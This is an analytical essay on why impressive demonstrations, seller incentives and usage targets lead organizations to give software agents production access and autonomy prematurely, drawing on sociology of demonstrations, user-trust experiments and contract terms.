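# How Impressive Demonstrations Lead Organizations to Give Software Agents Autonomy Too Early

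## What a demonstration shows and what it means to give an agent autonomy

A software agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing records or sending messages. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and maintain servers. Many organizations first see an agent in a demonstration, where the presenters choose the tasks and conditions. Some of these organizations later let the agent work on live systems with little supervision. People disagree about whether demonstrations lead organizations to grant this autonomy, and whether organizations tend to grant it too early.

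Suppose the head of engineering at an online retailer shows eight managers an agent working on a copy of the company's web shop, where the checkout page adds sales tax twice. In about four minutes, the agent reads the error reports, finds the faulty line, rewrites it and runs the tests, which pass. The managers are impressed, with good reason, because a similar repair once took a developer most of an afternoon. A month later, the agent has credentials for the live shop, including its order database, and repairs faults overnight unsupervised. The eight managers would give different answers if asked who decided to allow this.

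Nothing has gone wrong in this story, and perhaps nothing will. The program is the same in both scenes, but what it can reach and who checks its work before it takes effect have changed. In the meeting room the agent had no production access, meaning permission to read or change the live systems that customers or staff depend on. Nobody had yet granted it autonomy either. A grant of autonomy is a decision, explicit or by default, to let an agent act without a person approving each action. An organization can give either one without the other. An agent may work on the live shop and still need a developer's consent for every change, or it may act freely inside a test copy, where its mistakes do little harm. The retailer gave both without first running the usual pilot, a limited trial with real users or real data before general use. In a pilot, the agent faces faults as they occur rather than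 ones chosen for a demonstration.

### The ladder of access

Access comes in degrees. For the retailer's agent they would run roughly as follows.

1. Read only. The agent can look at logs, code and orders but can change none of them.
2. Propose changes. The agent writes a repair, and a developer who agrees with it carries it out.
3. Act after approval. The agent carries out the repair itself, once a person has agreed to that particular repair.
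4. Act within limits. The agent makes some kinds of repair without asking, say to page layout but not to payments.
5. Act freely. The agent does whatever its credentials permit.

An organization grants an agent autonomy when it moves the agent from rung 3 to rung 4. Agents on lower rungs can still do harm. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email can leak the records. An agent can also be on different rungs for different systems, so it may not have a single level of autonomy.

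An agent's rung in practice can differ from the one it was assigned. If the retailer's developers instruct the agent to ask before it touches the order database, but give it credentials that would let it delete the database, its instructions put it on rung 3 and its permissions put it on rung 5. Only its compliance with the instructions keeps it lower. The rungs can also differ when a developer approves the two-hundredth request of the week without reading it. An organization can move an agent up one rung at a time and require good results before each step, which is called staged access, but it has to choose to do so.

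An organization can grant an agent autonomy explicitly, when someone with the authority to do so signs off. It can also grant autonomy through a tool's settings. The tool may run commands without asking by default, or it may offer a box marked "don't ask again", which a developer ticks. An agent can also inherit its access from the employee who runs it. If it works under a senior developer's account, it can do whatever that developer can do. The retailer lets her delete the order database because it has had years to assess her judgment, but the agent gets the same power as soon as she starts it, without any such assessment.

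Early autonomy is hard to explain when it was granted by default or inherited, because such grants leave little trace. An investigator may find that there was never a meeting at which an impressed manager approved the agent's autonomy.

### When a grant is premature

A grant is premature when the evidence available at the time did not justify it, given what a failure could cost. The mention of cost means that the same evidence can suffice for one grant and fall far short for another. Twenty good results in a row might be enough to let an agent sort incoming email by topic, where a mistake wastes a minute. They would be thin support for letting it issue refunds unsupervised. (How much a run of successes can prove is partly a matter of arithmetic.)

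Whether a grant of autonomy was premature depends on the evidence the organization had at the time, so a ruined database doesn't prove that somebody trusted the agent too soon. A second retailer, for example, might run an agent on copies of its own past faults for six months, keep backups, and then allow the agent to change only page layouts. If a bug in the shop software, unknown even to the software's maker, then turned one layout change into a day of lost orders, that retailer would have made a sound decision and had bad luck. The first retailer's grant was premature because it relied on a four-minute demonstration, even if the agent runs for a year without an incident.

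Judging by outcomes would get both cases wrong. It would also distort any count of them, because lucky escapes go unnoticed. A list of agent incidents records only bad outcomes, so it will include some grants of autonomy that were reasonable when people made them and miss the premature ones that ended well.

The word "available" in the definition is vague. If it covered only what the managers had seen, a company could excuse itself by never reading the warnings. A fairer reading includes whatever the company could have learned with modest effort, for instance by running the agent on last month's faults. What counts as modest effort is a matter of judgment, so reasonable people will classify some cases differently.

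### What sociologists found about demonstrations

Sociologists studied technology demonstrations long before AI agents existed. Perriam (2018), in *Theatres of Failure*, traces this research back to studies of Robert Boyle, who demonstrated his air pump to an audience of gentlemen in the seventeenth century so that they could witness new knowledge. Bruno Latour, writing about Louis Pasteur's public trial of an anthrax vaccine, called this kind of event a "theatre of proof", where the audience comes to be persuaded that a scientific proposition is true.

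Wally Smith argued in 2009 that demonstrations of information technology are a different sort of theatre. He looked at sellers showing products to prospective customers, and called these demonstrations a "theatre of use". The presenter acts as if the system were already installed and working, so that the customers can picture it in their own working day. In a comparison that Perriam quotes, Smith likens the presenter to a vacuum-cleaner salesman in a customer's house. The salesman and the householder would both agree that "he is not really cleaning the floor". He is showing how somebody would clean it with his machine.

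On Smith's account, presenters and their audiences both know that a demonstration involves some artifice. This counts against the crudest explanation of early autonomy, that gullible managers mistake a show for the real thing. Selecting what to show need not be sinister either. Catelijne Coopmans, who worked inside a medical imaging company while studying it, found that staff adjusted their conference demonstrations to whoever was watching, giving more detail to likely clients and less to competitors who might copy the product.

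People who know that a demonstration is staged may still not know how much of it is. *Behind the Curtain*, a Just Tech essay based on a year of research inside a robotics laboratory, describes demonstrations whose audiences had no way to check. At one conference, a speaker asked a humanoid robot for a hug and got one, while an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled its every movement out of the audience's sight. At a robot race, four engineers worked around a single machine, two steering it and two supporting a frame to catch it if it fell, and the camera operator kept all four out of the picture. In the laboratory, months of failed attempts to open a bottle led to one success, which filled one second of a video.

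The essay concludes that machine autonomy is itself a performance. A year in one laboratory is not enough to establish that, and the conclusion fits robots on a stage better than programs that repair code. The narrower observation, that the audience saw the success but had no way to count the failures before it, applies well enough to both. The eight managers at the retailer were in the same position, unless one of them asked how many other faults the head of engineering had tried first.

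The sociologist Claude Rosental describes one demonstration almost minute by minute in a chapter of Eckel, Ernst and Schröter's collection *Tech* (2023). He did fieldwork at a one-day technology summit that an investment firm organized in Jerusalem in 2020. More than 23,000 people had registered, including 470 venture capitalists. In a session billed as "No Pitches, just Wow", a start-up's founder presented a Wi-Fi box that doubles as a radar and can detect when an elderly person falls. The presentation lasted just under eleven minutes, but the founder spent only a little over three of them on the demonstration and the rest on a pitch.

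The founder told the audience to expect "an interesting event". A visibly young actor playing an eighty-year-old called John then walked to a sofa, sat down, got up and fell over. Screens showed a red dot tracking him and a readout of his movements, then an alert to his son and a call for an ambulance.

The three-minute demonstration showed one fall, on a sparse stage, by a young man who knew he was going to fall. Beforehand, the founder had said that the radar could also count the people in a room and tell a human from an animal. Afterwards, he talked about factories, office buildings, smart cities and measuring how many people sit in front of a television. The demonstration showed none of this. It also didn't show how often the box misses a fall, or how often it calls an ambulance for a man who has merely dropped onto his bed. A care home would want both figures before relying on it.

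Rosental was more interested in what people did with demonstrations at the summit than in the radar's accuracy. Investors used them to decide whether to fund a company or partner with it. Entrepreneurs used them to find clients, journalists to get lively pictures, and politicians to associate themselves with progress. Rosental concludes that demonstrations not only prove and persuade but also bring people together around a device and give them something to exchange. The ASA Culture Section's *New Book Summary* (2021) attributes the same broad argument to Rosental's book *The Demonstration Society*, which covers alliances as well as proof and promotion and goes back to the "theatres of machines" of the Renaissance.

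An earlier article, *Formuler des promesses technologiques à l'aide de démos* (Rosental, 2019), examined two further demonstrations, one from the MIT Media Lab and one from a Silicon Valley software firm, and treated them as ways of making promises about technology. An investor can sensibly pay for a promise, since investors expect to wait and expect some of their bets to fail. But a manager who gives an agent credentials needs a system that already works, because the agent can use them immediately. A performance designed for investors may give that manager very little evidence that the system works.

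The audience may also come away trusting the people on stage more than the machine. *Shifting in and out of context*, an ethnographic study of a government-funded project to build an automated video surveillance system, reports that the researchers staged their work for their funder as ready to apply, and that this did more for their own credibility as "scientist-entrepreneurs" than for the system's. If the same happens with agents, the retailer's managers may have opened the live shop because they trusted their head of engineering, and the four minutes on screen may have served mainly to raise that person's standing. This is a guess based on a single project in another field, but trusting the presenter differs from misreading the evidence and would call for a different remedy.

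Demonstrations can still be useful. In *Working Artefacts*, Suchman, Trigg and Blomberg (2002) describe the prototype, an early version built to explore an idea, as a way to align developers' interests with those of the workplaces that would use the technology. They say a prototype succeeds when the people involved find it both familiar and recognizably new. The retailer's meeting may have served this purpose well. Developers and managers now share a picture of what an agent could do for the shop, though they still do not know how often it will do it correctly.

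*Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI* is much harsher. It places today's competitions, demonstrations and product launches in a tradition that runs back to the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. It argues that this tradition has mainly legitimized new machines and their owners rather than clarified what machine intelligence is. This seems too strong as a generalization. Eckel and colleagues discuss the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol as a demonstration in the form of a competition. That match did provide evidence of the program's ability, because an expert opponent chose the moves it had to answer. A demonstration can therefore be informative when somebody other than the exhibitor has the chance to make it difficult, but at the retailer nobody else had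 that chance.

### Four views of the handover

These studies examine demonstrations but do not track what access audiences later gave the agents they had watched. Opinions differ about this later step.

One view is that people mistake a demonstration for proof of reliability. Reliability means how consistently and predictably a system performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how bad its failures are. Another view is that sellers and managers push for agents to have autonomy because they stand to gain from it, and would do so even after a mediocre demonstration. Others disagree with both views and hold that people mostly extend autonomy as they use an agent and see its results, and that they often do so too late. A fourth view is that agents do damage because their credentials give them more access than their tasks require, regardless of why people adopted them.

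The parties disagree about what a demonstration proves. If the managers knew they were watching a show, as Smith's account suggests, then anyone who blames a mistaken inference has to say what the managers got wrong. The parties also disagree about what drives the decision to grant autonomy, which could be the demonstration, a sales target, weeks of uneventful use, or a default setting that nobody looked at. What causes the failures is a separate question, since an agent that errs no more often than its owners expected can still destroy a database if its credentials allow it. The parties also differ on what checks achieve. A compulsory pilot might have stopped the retailer from granting autonomy, or it might have delayed a useful tool for six months while developers kept repairing tax faults by hand.

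## The view that people mistake a demonstration for proof of reliability

The simplest explanation of early autonomy is that people conclude too much from a demonstration, which they can do even when they know it was staged. The retailer's managers see the agent repair the tax fault, which is a hard task for a developer. They judge the agent as they would a person, and assume that if it can do that, it can also fix a broken link or a misplaced button. So they expect it to fail rarely on the shop's other faults. Reading every repair before it goes live takes a developer's time and seems to have little benefit if the repairs are nearly always right, so the managers stop requiring it.

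Most of this reasoning would be sound if the agent were a new employee. People who can do a hard task can usually do related easier ones, which is why employers give candidates difficult tests. If the managers made a mistake, it was to assume the same of the agent. A person who can define "metaphor" can normally spot one in a text, but language models often pass one test of a concept and fail another that people who understood it would find easy. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this "potemkin understanding", a term it takes from Mancoridis and colleagues. An agent may also fail when it repeats a task it has just completed.

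### How people generalize from one answer to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) named this kind of inference the human generalization function. It maps what a person has seen a model get right or wrong to the probability that person then assigns to the model answering another question correctly.

To measure how people generalize from one answer to another, the researchers ran an online survey. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a particular question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, since people learn little about a model's arithmetic from its correct answer about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore trained a program to pick pairs that were more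 likely to change people's estimates, and collected 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task. People's inferences were fairly regular. Given one pair of questions that changed beliefs and one that did not, a small language model called BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time.

An example from the paper shows why this matters when people choose tasks for a model. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. But a user who has seen it do multivariable calculus will probably give it single-variable problems too, and so get more wrong answers from it than from the first.

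Vafa and colleagues then scored eight real models on how well people's expectations matched the models' performance. Let b be the probability a person assigns to the model being right, and let y be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score for one question is yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where the weight α reflects how bad it is to trust a wrong answer. Someone with that weight should use the model only where b is above α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

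At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569. At the 99% threshold it had the worst, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues explain this by arguing that larger models induce false confidence, because people see good answers and expect more good answers than they get. The reversal is suggestive, but the gap at the 99% threshold is tiny. The result also rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's estimates of what people would believe, rather than on anyone's decision to use a model.

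Another of their results fits the view less well. BERT predicted that people would change their minds 46% of the time after a wrong answer and only 32% of the time after a right one. A flawless demonstration shows people only right answers, which are less likely to change their minds, but it also keeps them from seeing the errors that would have influenced them more.

People find a success more persuasive when the task is hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do on school mathematics problems. The version they used got 82% of the problems right, and its results were unrelated to how hard people find each problem. The participants still expected it to do worse on the hard ones, although difficulty affected their predictions only about half as much as it did in a separate group who made predictions about a human. A success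 on a hard problem also raised their expectations more than a success on an easy one. This suggests that the head of engineering's demonstration was more persuasive because it showed a repair that had once taken an afternoon.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, and keep expecting this after they have seen evidence that they aren't.

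The pattern does not appear everywhere. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with errors planted in either the simplest or the most complex ones. If people judge AI as they judge each other, errors on easy diagrams should put them off more than errors on hard ones. The researchers predicted this, but participants were about equally willing to pay for the tool in both cases. Participants lowered their general expectations of AI slightly more after easy errors, so the effect may exist but be too weak to change what people do.

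The models in the 2024 experiments are now old, and current ones could easily solve most school mathematics problems. Whether people still expect too much of them depends on how evenly the remaining failures are spread. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organization. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A model can therefore still produce excellent results on some tasks and inadequate ones on similar tasks. However, Hong did not measure what people had expected of the models.

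### What people make of tools they have used

An organization that mistakes a demonstration for proof of reliability might correct the error just by using the agent. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) reviewed how companies market 102 products as AI agents and sorted the advertised uses into three groups: operating other software, creating things such as slides, and research or advice. They then watched 31 people who were new to agents attempt tasks of these kinds with two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. The participants planned a three-day holiday, made a slide deck, or worked out how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

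The participants mostly completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were simple and doable. They were impressed, and some stayed generous even when a task failed. Yet 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator tended to freeze when this happened, without an error message. Many of its users did not notice that anything had gone wrong, and one said, "I didn't realize it was failing." Others blamed the website or their own computer.

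Silent failures make it hard for use to correct a first impression, because people can't learn from failures they don't notice. But users did notice some problems. On a usability questionnaire scored out of 100, Operator averaged 88.8 for holiday planning and 69.8 for making slides, a task on which presentation websites frequently blocked it. About ten people rated each, so the averages are rough. Being impressed also did not always lead users to rely on the agents. The participant who called the agents' work "very comprehensive and thorough" also said they would plan a trip by hand first and then compare, because "I still don't trust it completely".

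Even experienced professionals have misjudged AI tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It involved 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. The developers forecast that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had also expected AI to save time, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

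The slowdown is probably out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that began in August 2025. In its raw results (METR, 2026), ten returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones about 4% less, though both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers this very weak evidence and suspects that the true speedup was larger, because developers who relied on AI most were reluctant to join a study that would make them do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without it.

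METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared the two models, so it doesn't show how accurately participants judged the help they got.

It is hard to say whether that judgment has improved. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR doubts that gains are as large as respondents report. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group of how much AI had added to the value of their work. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had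 overstated their gains. As of May 2026, the 2025 trial was the only study METR knew of that had both asked people how AI affected their work and measured the effect.

The trial only partly supports the view. It measured speed, and a developer can be wrong about speed while being right about how often the tool makes mistakes. It also involved no demonstration. Most of the developers had used language models for tens or hundreds of hours, and they still judged the effect on their speed too favorably. That weakens the hope that using a tool will correct people's misjudgments of it, but it also weakens the case against demonstrations, since the same error can arise without one.

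### What the camera left out

The participants in these studies saw what the systems really did, but a recorded demonstration can hide even that. In December 2023, Google launched its Gemini models with a six-minute video in which a person draws a duck, shuffles cups and plays rock-paper-scissors, while a voice comments as if the model were watching. A note under the video disclosed that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson then reported that the conversation had not taken place live. Google confirmed that its staff had prompted the model with still frames from the footage and typed text.

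Google had also published a blog post on how it made the video, and the post showed how much the prompts had helped. In the video, the model appears to recognize rock-paper-scissors by itself from a moving hand, but in the blog post it receives three pictures of the hand together, with a hint that this is a game. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, responded to the criticism by saying that the prompts and outputs were real, though shortened. He said the video illustrated what people could build with Gemini, and that Google had made it to inspire developers.

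That reply fits Smith's idea of a theatre of use quite well, but it is irrelevant to anyone who has to decide what the model can do unaided. Choosing the right answer from three pictures and a hint is a different skill from following a live scene. A viewer who generalized from the video would have been generalizing from an ability that nobody had shown, and allowing for the disclosed editing would not have corrected that mistake.

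The dispute about Devin concerned the task itself. Cognition, a start-up, introduced Devin in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". One of its videos showed Devin taking a job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Its description invited viewers to watch Devin make money there. The job was to run existing image-recognition models that detect damage to roads. Devin fixed several errors, got the models working, and produced a report with pictures.

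Carl Brown, a software developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the original job posting in April 2024. The client had asked for instructions on how to run the models on a rented Amazon server. The prompt given to Devin left out this request, and Devin did not provide the instructions. Brown also pointed out that some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written itself. He repeated the work in about 36 minutes, while the times shown on screen suggested that Devin had needed hours.

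Cognition's best defence was a number that it had already published. Its launch announcement reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of a sample of real software issues without help, far more than earlier systems had managed. This was a fair statement of a striking advance, and it also meant that Devin failed on about six issues in seven. A manager could have learned this in the time it takes to watch the video. (Whether a few minutes' reading counts as modest effort is one of the easier questions about what evidence was "available".)

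Both cases show that viewers can draw a worse inference from a staged demonstration than from an honest one. Tesla's 2016 video of a car driving itself drew similar complaints. But the critics of the Gemini and Devin videos examined what viewers saw, not what they did afterward. Gemini's critics published within days and Devin's within weeks, so a buyer who took a few months to decide would have had time to read them.

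### Whether first impressions last

People see a demonstration before they use the software, so its influence depends on whether early evidence outweighs what comes later. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people sometimes give the most weight to what they saw first and sometimes to the latest result. If the latest result dominates, the demonstration's influence should fade soon after real work begins.

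The effect of a first impression on trust seems to depend on expertise. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), Nourani and colleagues had people review an image classifier that made its errors either early or late, with the same overall accuracy. Participants who knew the subject and saw the errors early trusted the system less from then on, while those who knew the subject and saw correct answers early were better at adjusting their trust over time. Novices tended to rely on the system too much because they could not recognize its errors. A good first impression therefore did lasting harm mainly to people who could not check it, and the audience at a demonstration may include many such people.

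In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 people used what they believed was a single AI assistant for three unrelated tasks. The researchers had scripted it to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures, and varied the order. Participants carried their opinions of the assistant from one task to the next. When they rated it ten points higher at the end of one task, their expectations at the start of the next were three or four points higher. Someone who finished a task believing the assistant was right 90% of the time would therefore start the next with expectations 15 to 20 points higher than someone who finished believing it was right 40% of the time, before seeing how it did on the new task.

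The participants did revise these expectations as results came in, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. The rule treats a prior belief as if it were a record of past successes and failures. If a manager's confidence of 90% has the weight of ten past observations, a single failure should lower it by 0.9/11, to about 82%. Revising half as much would leave the manager at about 86%. The participants also saw the right answer after every attempt, which few workplaces provide. However, slow revision would preserve a bad first impression just as well as a good one.

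Anthis and colleagues' experiment resembles a demonstration more closely, because participants watched the tool make ten attempts before bidding for the chance to use it and earn 50 cents for each success. They bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had watched, a try would be worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. The bids also fell as errors increased, but by less than a third as much. Even after only one error, the average bid was well below 45 cents, so a nearly flawless demonstration did not make these people overconfident. Some of their caution may have been doubt about their own skill, since they had to write their own prompts.

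More feedback doesn't always correct the mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux had people decide 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or to an AI, and told them each time whether their choice had succeeded. The best policy was to use the AI only for problems that people find hard. By the end, 34% of those who worked with a human-like AI, with a name and a typing effect, chose it for every problem, compared with 15% of those who worked with the same AI presented as a "black box". Each group had just under 60 people, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a sizeable minority still held a wrong belief after dozens of results. Dreyfuss and Raux also use a mathematical model to argue that the same habit of mind makes people put off adopting AI for too long, while it still fails at tasks they find easy, and then use it for too much once they adopt it.

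Errors can also drive people away. In a field experiment by the same researchers, parents saw useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was mostly accurate. Of those who saw answers that missed the question in ways no person would, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw more understandable misses. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a similar result from 2006, in which people underrated a detector that failed on images they found easy. An agent that fails early on something trivial may therefore get less autonomy than its reliability warrants.

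There are signs outside the laboratory that people are correcting their overestimates of AI. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports on a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools improved over that time, so developers may have become more realistic, though the figures alone do not show the cause.

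Better evidence comes from what firms did. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied work records from 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Reviewing became the bottleneck that kept faster coding from turning into proportionately more software. On average, then, these firms did not stop checking, which is the step on which the whole explanation depends. An average can hide firms that did stop, and a firm may review code carefully while letting an agent act on its live database unwatched. (Users of coding agents also tend to approve more automatically as they gain experience, but that trust comes from use.)

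Reviewers learn from the errors they find, but they may not decide what access the agent gets. At the retailer, a developer who reads the agent's repairs would soon have a fair idea of how often they are wrong. The eight managers saw one repair succeed, and they may never see another unless somebody shows them the failures.

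## The view that sellers and managers push the handover

Some people hold that a demonstration mainly gives those who already want the agent an occasion to approve it, and that their incentives are the main reason for the handover. The retailer's agent might have got its credentials for the live shop even if all eight managers had understood that one repaired tax fault was weak evidence of how it would handle the next hundred. The head of engineering may have promised the board savings by the end of the quarter, and the seller's representative may have had a sales quota to meet.

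If this view is right, more honest demonstrations would have little effect, much less than changing what sellers earn or what companies reward their managers for.

### What sellers earn and what they owe

Many sellers charge for agents by use. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bills business customers for the fees their accounts run up at published rates. The usual unit is the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. An agent that waits overnight for a developer's approval uses no tokens, so it brings in no usage fees until it resumes work. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an investment analyst links the company's growth to customers "deploying more agents to complete more steps". Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) points out that companies are Anthropic's biggest customers, so its revenue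 could weaken if they spent less on AI.

However, charging by use rewards sellers for volume and only indirectly for autonomy. An agent that asks before every change still earns money for its seller if it makes many changes. A seller that charges a flat subscription profits more when customers use the agent less.

Sellers can also encourage autonomy through default settings. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Agents that operate a web browser were mostly at levels 4 and 5. After a user starts one of them, Perplexity's Comet, it carries on without asking.

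On business platforms, employees make most of the decisions while they are designing an agent. Once the agent is running, an incoming email or a changed database record can trigger it, and on six of the platforms it can then work without human involvement. A manager who watches a colleague build the agent therefore sees more human control than there will be later.

Other defaults are cautious. The command-line coding agents in the index ask for confirmation before editing files or running commands. HubSpot's agent builder, Breeze, requires approval for actions unless the customer chooses otherwise, although agents that start automatically can run without approval. The defaults therefore only partly support the view.

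Contracts support this view better. *Agentic AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance for companies that buy agents, explains that suppliers usually provide their software "as is", exclude liability for lost profits and lost data, and cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer paid. Its examples of losses that customers often cannot recover include a coding agent deleting a database. Anthropic's terms similarly limit each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits, revenue and data, with an exception for the duty to defend the other side against certain third-party claims, such as those over intellectual property.

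These caps are also common in other software contracts. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, compares contracts using data from TermScout, a company that rates them for fairness. In that data, 88% of AI vendors capped their liability, compared with 81% of online software vendors generally. Warranties that the product will perform as its documentation describes appeared in 17% of the AI contracts and 42% of the others. The same cap matters more when the software can act, because an agent can do damage that a program that only answers questions cannot, such as deleting the retailer's order database.

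An example with invented numbers shows how a cap on the seller's liability affects the risk each side would accept. A retailer pays $100,000 a year for its agent. The seller spends $40,000 of that on serving the retailer and keeps $60,000 as profit. The agent saves the retailer $200,000 a year in developers' time, or $100,000 after the fee. A serious failure would cost the retailer $5 million, but the seller would owe at most one year's fee.

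Let p be the probability of such a failure in a given year. The seller's expected profit is $60,000 − $100,000p, which is positive if p is below 60%. The retailer gets one fee back after a failure, so its expected gain is $100,000 − $4,900,000p, which is positive only if p is below about 2%.

| Yearly risk of a serious failure | Seller's expected profit | Retailer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $59,000 | $51,000 |
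| 2% | $58,000 | $2,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 | −$390,000 |
| 60% | $0 | −$2,840,000 |

Between 2% and 60%, the seller profits on average from a sale that loses the retailer money. The cap would have to rise to about $2.9 million, or 29 years of fees, to make the seller as cautious as the retailer.

The cap explains why a seller might urge a customer to let the agent act freely, but not why the customer agrees. The retailer in the example bears almost the whole loss, so it has good reason to refuse autonomy if it knows the risk is 10%. If a customer in this position agrees, either it does not know the risk or the people who decide for it do not bear the loss.

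### What a buyer can find out

Buyers usually cannot look up how risky an agent is. Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. For 23 agents, they found no information about outside testing. Only four had a system card of their own, a published report on how the developer tested the system and what risks it found. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

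Developers were somewhat more willing to publish evidence of what their agents can do. They released capability benchmark results for nine of the 30 agents, often without any safety evaluation. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer objects that many developers focus on the safety of the underlying language model. An agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, which tests of the model alone do not cover.

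For these counts, Staufer and colleagues worked mainly from public documents, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments, so some developers may have test results that they show privately to large customers. The index also describes the market of a year ago. Even a complete safety report would not give the retailer its own value of p, because nobody else has tested the agent on the retailer's shop.

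Still, the shortage of safety results makes it harder to tell whether an organization handed over control too early because of incentives or because it inferred too much from a demonstration. If a seller publishes impressive scores but no failure rates, even a careful manager may have little besides the demonstration to go on.

### Why managers push

The eight managers do not own the shop. If overnight repairs save money, the head of engineering gets the credit, but if the order database disappears, the shareholders bear most of the $5 million loss. The seller is in a similar position, gaining personally while others bear most of the loss. Dismissal is a real penalty for the head of engineering, but it does not grow with the size of the damage.

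Some companies strengthen this incentive by setting targets for AI use. Amazon aims to have 80% of its developers use AI for coding at least once a week and closely monitors progress, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, which draws on Financial Times reporting.

Amazon both uses and sells coding agents. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) reports that Amazon used a November 2025 memo to steer its engineers toward Kiro, its own coding agent, and away from outside products. Some developers objected because Amazon's cloud business sells access to Claude Code, a rival agent. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* recounts that one of them predicted customers would ask why they should trust a tool that Amazon had not approved for its own staff. Amazon later gave its engineers a wider choice of tools.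 The objection shows that a technology company's internal use of a product is a kind of demonstration to customers, which gives its managers a commercial reason to want high usage figures.

Measures of AI use can stop reflecting the work being done. Amazon employees built a leaderboard called KiroRank that scored colleagues on their AI activity, and some ran the tools on trivial tasks to climb it. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers complained about their low AI use. Amazon closed the leaderboard, and its head of engineering, Dave Treadwell, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," according to the Miami Herald. Meta had a similar leaderboard, also built by an employee. Roytburg (2026) notes in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon had told employees their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several feared their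 managers were watching anyway.

Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘If you want to get promoted’* that Julie Sweet, chief executive of the consulting firm Accenture, regards use of the company's AI tools as a condition of promotion. Sweet compares this to requiring employees to use a computer, and says the company first spent three years getting them used to the technology. The policy exempts staff in 12 European countries and those on US federal contracts, according to Fortune (2026), which also reports that KPMG, another consulting firm, began grading employees' use of AI in its 2026 reviews.

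The most detailed evidence on the effects of such a target comes from a Chinese medical-device company. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws on the full text of every query that employees sent to the company's internal AI assistant. In the first month, only 14.8% of the staff who had access tried it. The chief executive's office then ordered about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month, and threatened those who repeatedly fell short with a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay.

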